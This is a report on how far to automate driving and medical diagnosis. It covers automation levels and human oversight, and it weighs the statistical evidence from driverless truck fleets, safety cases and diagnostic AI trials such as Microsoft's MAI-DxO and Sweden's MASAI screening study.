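# How far to automate skilled work: human oversight and responsibility in trucking and medical diagnosis

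## The question, and how automation is classified

Trucking and medicine both depend on skilled people whose mistakes can kill. In both fields, companies have begun to let machines work without a person in charge, in a few places and under narrow conditions. In Texas, tractor-trailers running Aurora Innovation's software carry freight 240 miles between Dallas and Houston on Interstate 45 with nobody driving. Fung (2026), in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, described two of them in bumper-to-bumper traffic. One let several cars in from an on-ramp, and the other changed lanes to make room for a truck on the shoulder. Mogg (2026) noted in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* that some autonomous trucks in the state do not even carry a backup driver.

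Adults in Utah can get a first prescription for an acne cream through Nolla Derm, an app from Nolla Health. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The software produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription 10 to 15 minutes later, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. After that, if the pilot meets its safety targets and the state agrees in writing, the app may issue prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

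This report asks how far to automate skilled work in trucking and medical diagnosis. Even if a machine drives or diagnoses better than most people do, someone still has to notice when it fails, deal with whatever it cannot do, and answer for the harm. Human oversight means the arrangements by which a person can notice, correct or stop what an automated system does. It takes money and time, and it sometimes misses the errors it is meant to catch.

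### Tasks and jobs

People who argue about automation often confuse tasks with jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as keeping a truck in its lane or reading an X-ray. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Labor economists have long relied on this distinction. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003) sorted tasks by whether a programmer could write down the rules for doing them. They classified truck driving as a task where computers had little to offer, and medical diagnosis as one where computers would help experts without replacing them. Machine learning, in which software finds its rules in data, has since undermined both classifications, though it has changed the tasks much more than the jobs.

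In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) observed that self-driving trucks have seemed on the verge of success for a very long time, and that highway haulage mostly consists of driving down a highway along a known route. That makes it look easy to automate, but long-haul drivers also do a good deal of other work. Before setting off, they couple the trailer, check the brakes, tires and lights, and make sure that the load cannot shift. On the way, they refuel, stop at weigh stations and roadside inspections, and in winter may fit snow chains. If a tire blows, they put out warning triangles and arrange the repair. At the destination, they deal with the loading dock, the paperwork and sometimes a dispute with the customer about damaged goods. A company that removes the driver has to give this work to someone else or redesign the trip so that the work does not arise.

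Diagnosis has the same structure, with naming the disease as one step among several. A written test case sets out the symptoms, but with a real patient someone has to draw out the history from a person who may forget or conceal things, examine them, and choose tests that are worth their cost and risk. Someone also has to judge what is urgent and reconsider if the treatment fails. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2015) even counts a failure to explain the problem to the patient as a diagnostic error in itself.

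Many critics expect trouble in the surrounding steps. Since January 2026, Utah has allowed an AI system from another company, Doctronic, to renew existing prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported critics' fears that such a system may miss warning signs a physician would notice, and that patients with an addiction could manipulate it into renewing drugs a doctor would refuse. Both objections would apply even if the software matched drugs to written records perfectly.

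### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the scale that most regulators and manufacturers use to classify vehicle automation. The scale covers only the driving task, which consists of steering, accelerating, braking, and watching and responding to the road. It does not cover a truck driver's other duties, such as setting out warning triangles, securing cargo and doing paperwork.

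| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings or acts for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest and watch the road |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and correct errors at once |
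| 3 | Conditional automation | Performs the whole driving task under set conditions | Stay ready to take over on request |
| 4 | High automation | Performs the whole driving task under set conditions and deals with its own failures | Nothing, while the system is driving |
| 5 | Full automation | Does the same wherever a human driver could drive | Nothing |

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions, so the term applies to Level 3 and above.

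For an empty cab, the most important distinction is between Level 3 and Level 4. If thick fog comes down or a sensor fails at Level 3, the system issues a request to the person in the driver's seat, who is allowed to read a book until then. That person must work out what is happening and take the wheel, perhaps within seconds, so safety depends on their being awake and reacting quickly. At Level 4, nobody needs to respond. When the vehicle cannot continue, the system itself must bring it to a minimal risk condition, which is a safe state such as standing on the shoulder. How safe that state is depends on the road. If there is no shoulder and the truck stops in a live lane, other drivers can still run into it.

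A truck with nobody aboard must be at least Level 4. A Level 4 truck can still carry an observer in the cab, and it stays at Level 4 as long as its safety does not depend on the observer taking over.

"Level 4" also means little without the operating domain, the conditions a system is approved for. For a truck these might be particular highways, speeds and kinds of weather. A shuttle that circles a parking lot at walking pace and a 40-ton truck on the interstate can both be Level 4. Level 5 is Level 4 without those limits, and no company sells it. A driverless truck company therefore expands by widening the domain, one route or one type of weather at a time, while its level stays the same. The scale classifies how driving tasks are divided between human and system and doesn't measure how well they are done, so a system that drives badly but needs no human help would still count as Level 4.

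### The nearest medical equivalents

Medicine has no scale as well established as the driving levels. In *High-performance medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol (2019) used those levels as an analogy and argued that medicine should not aim for Level 4 or 5. A cruder distinction is commonly used between assistive AI, which advises a person who decides, and autonomous AI, which decides or acts without prior human approval.

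There are still rough levels between the two. At the lowest, a doctor reaches a diagnosis and then consults the software for a second opinion, or the software drafts a reading of a scan and the doctor corrects and signs it. Either way, the doctor must check everything, as a driver must at Level 2. At a higher level, software settles routine cases and passes the rest to a person, a step known as escalation. Doctronic's system does this only for renewals, and the company says that it refers a request to a human physician if there is any doubt. Nolla Derm comes closest to Level 4 once doctors stop approving its prescriptions in advance. Its operating domain is narrow. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) described a service for adults in Utah that offers no oral drugs and does not cover severe acne. Nothing in medicine corresponds to Level 5, which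 would mean a system licensed to diagnose and treat anyone for anything.

The analogy between driving and medicine is weakest on time. Escalation resembles the Level 3 request to take over, but a driver has seconds to respond, while a doctor who receives a doubtful acne case may have days. This makes the doctor a far more credible fallback than a driver who has been reading. However, medicine has no equivalent of pulling onto the shoulder. Declining to decide does little harm to a patient with mild acne, but it could seriously harm one who has chest pain or whose blood pressure tablets run out tomorrow. Nolla Health chose acne partly for this reason, calling it "well understood, low risk", and evidence from such a condition applies only weakly to a dangerous one.

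### Where the person stands

Another set of terms describes the person's position. A person is in the loop when nothing takes effect until they approve it. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. A person is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene in time.

These terms fit single decisions better than whole systems. A truck at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet every second, so staff in a distant office are out of the loop when it has to brake for a stopped car. The same staff may be closely involved when the truck has halted at confusing roadworks. They can then offer remote assistance, which means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice while the system keeps driving.

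The Utah acne pilot shows how ambiguous "on the loop" can be. The pilot begins with prior review, in which a doctor checks a decision before it takes effect, which plainly puts the doctor in the loop. It then moves to retrospective review, in which doctors check decisions afterwards, first all of them and eventually a 10% sample, as ABC News reported. One could describe these doctors as on the loop, since they can spot a bad pattern and have the company correct it. But for a patient who has already started on the wrong cream, the doctor was out of the loop when the decision took effect. Retrospective review therefore protects later patients better than the current one, and it suits decisions where errors are mild and reversible.

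In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a finer classification. They divided skilled work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the decision stage, they used a ten-point scale. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, and one step higher it gives the person a limited time to veto it. Above that, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the top it acts without regard to the person.

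Aurora's truck automates all four stages. Its sensors scan the road, software identifies a vehicle on the shoulder and predicts how the traffic will move, the system selects a lane change, and it turns the wheel. (There is a small gap in the last stage. According to Fung, the trucks cannot honk on their own.)

The acne app is more mixed. The patient does much of the acquiring, by scanning their face and answering questions, so the result depends on how well they scan and how honestly they answer. Software does the analysis. It also makes the decision, but people set the options; the company told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system can select only from preapproved treatment pathways. The software then issues the prescription, and the patient applies the cream. When the pilot moves from prior to retrospective review, the decision no longer waits for a doctor, though the analysis can stay the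 same. Much of the dispute over oversight is about this change, which a single label such as "AI prescribing" hides.

### Two ways of being wrong

Judging whether a machine diagnoses better than a person requires more than a single percentage. Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears.

If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease, it correctly flags 45 of the sick people and correctly clears 855 of the 950 healthy people, so it is right for 900 people. But it also flags the other 95 healthy people, so about two-thirds of the 140 people it flags are healthy. A useless test that cleared everyone would be right for 950 people and would miss every sick person.

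Most diagnostic software produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a positive result. With a lower threshold, the software might catch 49 of the 50 sick people but wrongly flag 190 healthy ones. Whether four more diagnoses are worth 95 more false alarms depends on the disease, the follow-up test and who pays for it. More accurate software eases this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Automated trucks involve a similar trade-off. Braking for every shadow means a truck will rarely hit anything, but it makes it more likely that other drivers will hit the truck from behind.

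Companies often report instead the rate at which doctors agree with the software. Nolla Health reports agreement on more than 96% of treatment recommendations, and Doctronic's data showed a match with human doctors in more than 99% of cases. Such figures do not separate the two kinds of error. The disagreements could be minor, such as which cream to use, or they could be missed diagnoses. And when the doctor is wrong and the software agrees, the shared mistake counts in the software's favor.

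### Three positions

Some people would automate a task as soon as a machine does it better than the people who do it now. In their view, keeping a human in charge after that point means accepting avoidable deaths, delays or costs.

Others want a person to make every decision. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, warned in a statement quoted by Axios that AI "without physician input" poses serious risks to patients and physicians. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) to pilots that start with physician review and then let it become "episodic rather than continuous".

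A third camp would extend autonomy case by case, giving a specific system more freedom under specific conditions as evidence comes in. Utah law takes this approach. It lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign agreements that adjust an existing rule for a specific product "for a limited, supervised period", according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

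## What driverless trucks have shown on the road

Autonomy can be extended case by case only if someone can tell when the evidence is good enough. This is hard in trucking because serious crashes are rare even with human drivers. Driverless trucks have a good record on American highways so far, but they have not driven far enough for it to prove much. Developers therefore rely mostly on engineering evidence to argue that their trucks are safe, and independent truckers complain that nobody outside the companies is required to check that evidence.

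### The fleets in late 2026

Aurora opened its driverless Dallas–Houston service in spring 2025. It passed 100,000 driverless miles that October, according to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 250,000 in January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). By June 2026 the total was 440,000 miles on ten routes across the southern US, as Paxton reported. One route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, is 600 miles long.

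A handful of trucks did most of this driving. In late 2025 Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, expected to have ten driverless trucks running by the end of the year, according to TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. The fleet should now grow much faster. Aurora launched a second generation of trucks in July 2026, and FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) gave a production target of 1,000 trucks a year. Aurora plans to run 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026).

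"Driverless" in these totals means that software did the driving, though someone may have been in the cab. For most of the period, Aurora's trucks carried what its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) called a "partner-requested observer". Aurora planned to operate its new trucks without one, but they entered service after it had driven the 440,000 miles, so a person was aboard for most of that distance.

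An observer aboard the truck can change its safety record by grabbing the wheel a second before a collision, because the prevented collision never enters the statistics. The developer can correct for this by simulating what the software would have done, but the estimate is only as good as the simulation, whereas miles driven with nobody aboard don't need the correction.

Kodiak AI, Aurora's main American rival, has plenty of experience running trucks with no one in the cab, but not on interstates. Since December 2024 its trucks have hauled for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. By the end of September 2026, 37 trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). At an average of 20 miles an hour, that would be more than a million miles, well beyond Aurora's total.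 But the driving is slow, so it is little evidence of how a truck would handle traffic merging at 65 miles an hour.

Kodiak is preparing to carry Ikea's freight on Interstate 45. Berthiaume (2026), in *Ikea to debut autonomous middle-mile delivery*, described this as the full deployment of a technology that Ikea had piloted for four years. In September the trucks still carried a safety observer, who the company said was not having to take control. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that Kodiak would remove the observer by the end of the year. Fisher (2026) noted in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* that on December 1 the company was still nearing its driverless highway debut.

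Volvo Autonomous Solutions also runs freight in Texas using Aurora's software. It plans to start driverless operations in the first quarter of 2027, according to Aurora (2026). The Shanghai company Westwell builds autonomous trucks for ports, which Paxton counts among the best places to automate. But a port operator can control who else is on the road, so success there is weak evidence that driverless trucks will work on public highways.

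### "No collisions" and "no attributed collisions"

Aurora reports "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" for its driverless system, the Aurora Driver. This is a narrower claim than having had no collisions, because Aurora can leave out a crash it blames on another driver, such as a car running into the back of a driverless truck.

The company's attribution of blame may well be fair, but it is judging crashes involving its own trucks, and blame is not always clear. A truck that brakes needlessly may still be legally blameless for the rear-end crash that follows, so a count of all collisions is useful too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes above a certain severity that involve an ADS, whoever was at fault. It does not require them to report mileage with those crashes, so outsiders depend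 on the companies for the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

The distinction also affects comparisons with human drivers, because official statistics count every crash that involves a truck. In its Large Truck Crash Causation Study, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, assigned the critical reason for the crash to 55% of the trucks involved. Comparing only the collisions attributed to Aurora with all crashes involving human-driven trucks would therefore make Aurora look nearly twice as safe, even if it drove no better than humans.

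### What zero crashes can prove

Even if Aurora's trucks had been in no crashes of any kind, their true crash rate could still be above zero, since a mediocre driver can also go a long time without an accident. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if no events occur in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*.

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of a crash-free record over *n* miles would be less than 5%.

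For 440,000 miles, the bound is 3 divided by 0.44 million, or about 6.8 crashes per million miles. For comparison, police reported about 524,000 crashes involving large trucks in 2021, according to the FMCSA's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2021*. Large trucks drove roughly 327 billion miles that year, so the rate was about 1.6 crashes per million miles. About 1% of the crashes were fatal, or 1.6 per 100 million miles.

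Even a perfect record over this distance would be compatible with a crash rate anywhere from nearly zero to four times that of trucks with human drivers. For fatal crashes, the upper bound is more than 400 times the human rate, which is too high to be useful.

Over 440,000 miles, human drivers would average 0.7 police-reported crashes and have about an even chance of having none. If only crashes attributed to the truck counted, the chance of a clean record would be around 70%, so most groups of ordinary truckers would match Aurora's record.

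### How many miles it would take

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, made this argument famous. It dealt with cars, for which the US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

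Showing that the machine is better takes much longer, because the company then has to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock worked this out for a car whose true death rate was 20% below the human one. For an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles. Their method gives these distances for trucks:

| Type of crash | Rate for trucks with human drivers | Crash-free miles needed to show the system is no worse | Miles needed to show it is better, if its true rate is 20% lower |
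|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 1.6 per million miles | 1.9 million | About 77 million |
| Fatal crash | 1.6 per 100 million miles | 190 million | About 7.7 billion |

If Aurora gets its 200 trucks and each drives 200,000 miles a year, the fleet will cover the 1.9 million miles needed for the easiest of these comparisons in under three weeks. That annual mileage is ambitious but plausible for a truck that doesn't have to stop for a driver to sleep. At the same rate, the fleet would take almost five years to cover the crash-free distance needed for fatal crashes, and nearly two centuries to cover the last distance in the table.

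These calculations somewhat favor the developers. The "no worse" column assumes no crashes. A single crash would raise the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7, increasing the required distance by more than half. The human benchmark is also too lenient, because it covers city streets, icy roads and all trucks from delivery trucks upward, while Aurora drives mainly on southern interstates. Interstates have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so human truckers on the same routes would have a lower crash rate than the benchmark.

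The trucks also change between versions. Aurora's total mileage up to June came from its first generation of hardware, and the new fleet uses the second. Strictly speaking, miles are evidence only about the version that drove them. Nobody applies this fully, because the count would restart with each software update. But counting earlier miles toward a new version requires separate evidence that the update left the relevant behavior unchanged or improved it.

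### What Waymo's cars add

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a far larger record. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is enough driving for statistical comparisons to start being useful.

Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with no human driver to human crash rates on surface streets in the same areas, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury, though the 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 39% to 99%. The researchers worked for Waymo, but they used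 crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA, so others can check much of the analysis.

This is good evidence that an ADS can drive more safely than people within its operating domain. It doesn't establish that another company's software is safe in a truck, and there are physical reasons for caution.

A fully loaded 80,000-pound truck traveling at 65 miles an hour needs about 525 feet to stop in good conditions, compared with 316 feet for a car, according to Utah's Department of Transportation. A driverless truck must therefore detect a stopped vehicle, with enough certainty to brake, more than 200 feet earlier than a car would. At 65 miles an hour, the truck also carries over 90 times the kinetic energy of a two-ton car at 30, so a mistake that would cause minor damage in a car on a city street could kill several people on the interstate. Because a truck bends where the tractor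 meets the trailer, hard braking or a sudden swerve can fold the two together. These maneuvers can also tip over a badly placed load, so some evasive moves that work for a car may be unsafe for a truck.

Waymo's experience on freeways shows that a driving record can transfer poorly to a different kind of road, even with the same cars. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them the following May, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an imminent hazard to public safety (Popa, 2026,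 *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo said that the recent incidents on the US 101 freeway caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a crash count would not include them, just as it would not include any other case where a car drives among road workers without hitting anyone. Trucks also do most of their work on freeways. A regulator would want to see how Aurora's and Kodiak's trucks handle work zones before relying on their own short record or Waymo's long one, although the Waymo incidents don't show that these trucks have the same fault.

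### The safety case

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need ways besides driving to show safety. The industry's main answer is the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aurora completed one before it launched in 2025, and Kodiak is finishing its own for highway driving.

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that the truck is acceptably safe on a given route with nobody aboard. The developer divides this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. One branch might run from "the truck responds safely to its own failures" to "if the main computer loses power at 65 miles an hour, the backup brings the truck to the shoulder". At the end of each branch there should be evidence, which comes from several kinds of work:

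- In simulation, engineers can take one awkward merge from the road and vary the speeds, gaps and weather thousands of times. They can also run crashes that would be too dangerous to stage.
- On a closed track, they use real trucks with dummy pedestrians and parked vehicles. This tests the brakes and tires as well as the software, and shows whether the simulation predicts what a real truck does.
- In fault injection, they break things on purpose, for example by blinding a sensor or cutting the power to a steering motor, and see whether the truck still reaches a minimal risk condition.

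Road miles remain part of the evidence, mainly as a check on how often each hazard occurs.

This approach is especially useful for rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that a truck meets a large piece of debris in its lane once in 100,000 miles, and that simulation and track tests show it failing to avoid the debris one time in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives one such collision per billion miles, which is too rare for any fleet to confirm by driving. Kodiak's method is similar. According to CFi.CN, the company uses probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the likelihoods of individual failures, and a simulation tool that searches for potential risks.

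But each number in such a calculation can be wrong. If debris mostly falls at night, and the truck's sensors also work worst then, the multiplication understates the danger. The calculation also omits any hazard that nobody thought of. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, said in September that "we know exactly what stands between us and driver-out long-haul operations". He can only be right about the hazards on the company's list. Waymo knew about the hazard of construction zones by May and took corrective action, but its cars still drove into one in November.

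Kodiak measures its progress by the share of claims and supporting evidence in its long-haul safety case that it considers materially complete, a figure it publishes, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That share rose from 84% in February to 93% at the end of August and 99% at the end of October. Kodiak says it will not start driverless highway service until the whole case is complete.

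The percentage measures how much of the paperwork and testing is finished, not whether the truck is 99% safe or can handle 99% of situations. The last 1% could be a formality or the hardest problem. Kodiak itself decides when a claim is complete, while also promising investors a launch by the end of the year.

### The objection that this is self-certification

The Owner-Operator Independent Driver Association, which represents truckers who own their trucks, has criticized this last point. In March 2026 its president, Todd Spencer, wrote to Congress to oppose a bill that would require manufacturers to develop a safety case but to submit it to the Department of Transportation only on request, so the government might not see it before deployment, or at all. According to *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would allow autonomous manufacturers to self-certify* (Abbott, 2026), Spencer wrote that the bill would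 let driverless trucks onto the road on the strength of "unverified assertions" by companies that have a vested interest in selling them.

Spencer gave examples from trucking itself. The FMCSA let manufacturers certify their own electronic logging devices, which record drivers' hours, and has had to withdraw one after another. It also let driving schools certify themselves, and has since removed thousands of schools and instructors from its database. Spencer's members have a vested interest too, since they would have to compete with driverless trucks, but the examples are still apt.

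Developers can reply that the US regulates all motor vehicles this way. Manufacturers certify that their own cars and trucks meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA tests some of them afterwards and can force a recall. Developers can also argue that a company whose truck kills someone faces ruinous lawsuits, and that they already publish more than the law requires. Kodiak, for example, released a new safety report in December 2026 (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks*).

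The comparison with ordinary vehicles is weaker than it looks because outsiders can more easily check whether those vehicles meet the rules. A federal braking standard specifies a speed, a load and a maximum stopping distance, so anyone with a truck and a test track can test whether it complies. The bill requires a safety case to show that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk", which no outsider can check without the company's data, simulator and reasoning. A published report is only a summary that the company has chosen to release. Lawsuits and recalls put pressure on developers mostly after somebody has been hurt.

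Spencer is right that a safety case nobody outside the company reads amounts to self-certification. This is an objection to the secrecy more than to the method, and the independent validation he asked for is compatible with keeping safety cases. An outside engineer could read the full document, rerun a sample of the simulations, and choose a few faults to inject without telling the company in advance.

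## What diagnostic AI has shown in tests and in clinics

Diagnostic software is easier to compare with people than driverless trucks are, because diagnostic errors are common enough to count in a few hundred cases and researchers can give the same case to a doctor and a machine. On written cases, AI now beats doctors by wide margins. The evidence from real clinics is narrower. The best comes from breast screening, where software has helped radiologists find more cancers with less work, though a radiologist still read every scan.

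### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one of the widest leads over doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the benchmark Microsoft built to test it. In October 2026, *Science* published a peer-reviewed version with new results.

The benchmark turns written cases into exercises. A doctor or an AI system first sees two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and low oxygen. They can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would reveal that the test wouldn't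 help. Another model grades the final diagnosis, and the benchmark adds up what the tests would have cost.

MAI-DxO runs an existing language model as a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after every finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks that the orders are valid. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives its diagnosis.

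In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, then confirmed the answer with a targeted test, for a total of $795.

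In the *Science* version, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). Its lead over doctors depends on what the doctors could use. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists got 20% right, but Microsoft had barred them from search engines, language models and all other outside sources, partly because the answers were online. For *Science*, Microsoft also reported that doctors who could consult textbooks and online references scored 36%, against 22% for doctors without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Reference material therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between doctors and MAI-DxO.

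These doctors still worked alone. In practice, a family doctor would refer a puzzling case to a specialist, and Microsoft did not test teams of specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that no single doctor could be expected to master such a range of cases. The result is good evidence that the software has more medical knowledge than a generalist, but weaker evidence that it would diagnose patients better than a hospital would.

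MAI-DxO achieved its accuracy without ordering every test. In the 2025 version, the average cost per case was $2,963 for the doctors, $7,850 for o3 alone and $2,396 for one MAI-DxO setting that was right 79.9% of the time. The estimates use one American health system's prices and leave out discomfort, delay and the risks of the tests.

The *Science* version added 325 emergency department admissions, which are closer to ordinary work. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of these correctly and generalists 46.8%, a large lead but narrower than on the journal's cases.

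### Emergency patients on paper

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested an agent called MIRA in an electronic health record system cut off from any real hospital. MIRA interviews the patient by chat, asks for examination findings, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, books operations and arranges admission. The cases came from 574 people whom Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had treated for one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. A second language model played each patient, using only the history in the hospital's notes.

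MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases, ranging from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. On the 311 cases that doctors also worked through, MIRA scored 87.8%. Four board-certified doctors scored 78.1%, and a group of four residents and two board-certified doctors, closer to the usual staffing of a German emergency department, scored 71.1%.

Working under the same conditions as MIRA may have held both groups of doctors back. Hospitals normally let a doctor order a standard panel of blood tests, but here they had to pick each measurement from a list of 246. The board-certified doctors requested 28% of the blood measurements that the real patients had received, and MIRA requested 51%. MIRA's lead was widest for pancreatitis (95.2% against 78.6%), which doctors usually confirm with a blood test, so part of the gap could come from the tedium of using the list. A referee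 of the first draft made a similar complaint in the peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), calling the task "optimized for an AI agent not a human". Ferber and colleagues added the board-certified group after that review, but gave it the same task.

Another study from Beth Israel, published in *Science* in spring 2026, came closer to real conditions because it used patient records that had not been adapted into an exercise. Researchers gave a language model emergency patients' records as they stood at three moments, from triage to admission. Overall, the model was more accurate than two experienced physicians, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, concluded that it "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".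 The model, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) still advised doctors to use such models only in addition to their own judgment until someone has tested them on patients as they arrive.

A less favorable study from the same spring, by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, found that leading models usually named the right final diagnosis but did worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms (HealthDay, *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). That list matters most early on, when it determines which tests the patient gets, so a model that does well once the test results are in may be less reliable at deciding which tests to run. The two studies are compatible, since a model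 can leave many diseases off the list and still do better than a doctor given the same few facts.

### The MASAI trial

In all of these studies, the patients had already received their care, so a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. The strongest evidence from live practice is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. Its final results appeared in *The Lancet* in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

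The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, software first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

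The researchers counted both the cancers that radiologists found at screening and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists may have missed an interval cancer at screening, or it may have grown quickly afterwards. The detection and workload figures below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the sensitivity and specificity figures come from Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

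| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44.2% lower | Standard |

The AI group did at least as well on every measure, and radiologists had little more than half as much reading to do. This is a strong case for using the software in a health service that is short of radiologists.

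It is less certain whether AI-supported screening also makes women healthier. Judging by the rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* noted that this drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant. If all 75 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should also have fallen by about 75. Most of the extra cancers must therefore have been ones that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, or never.

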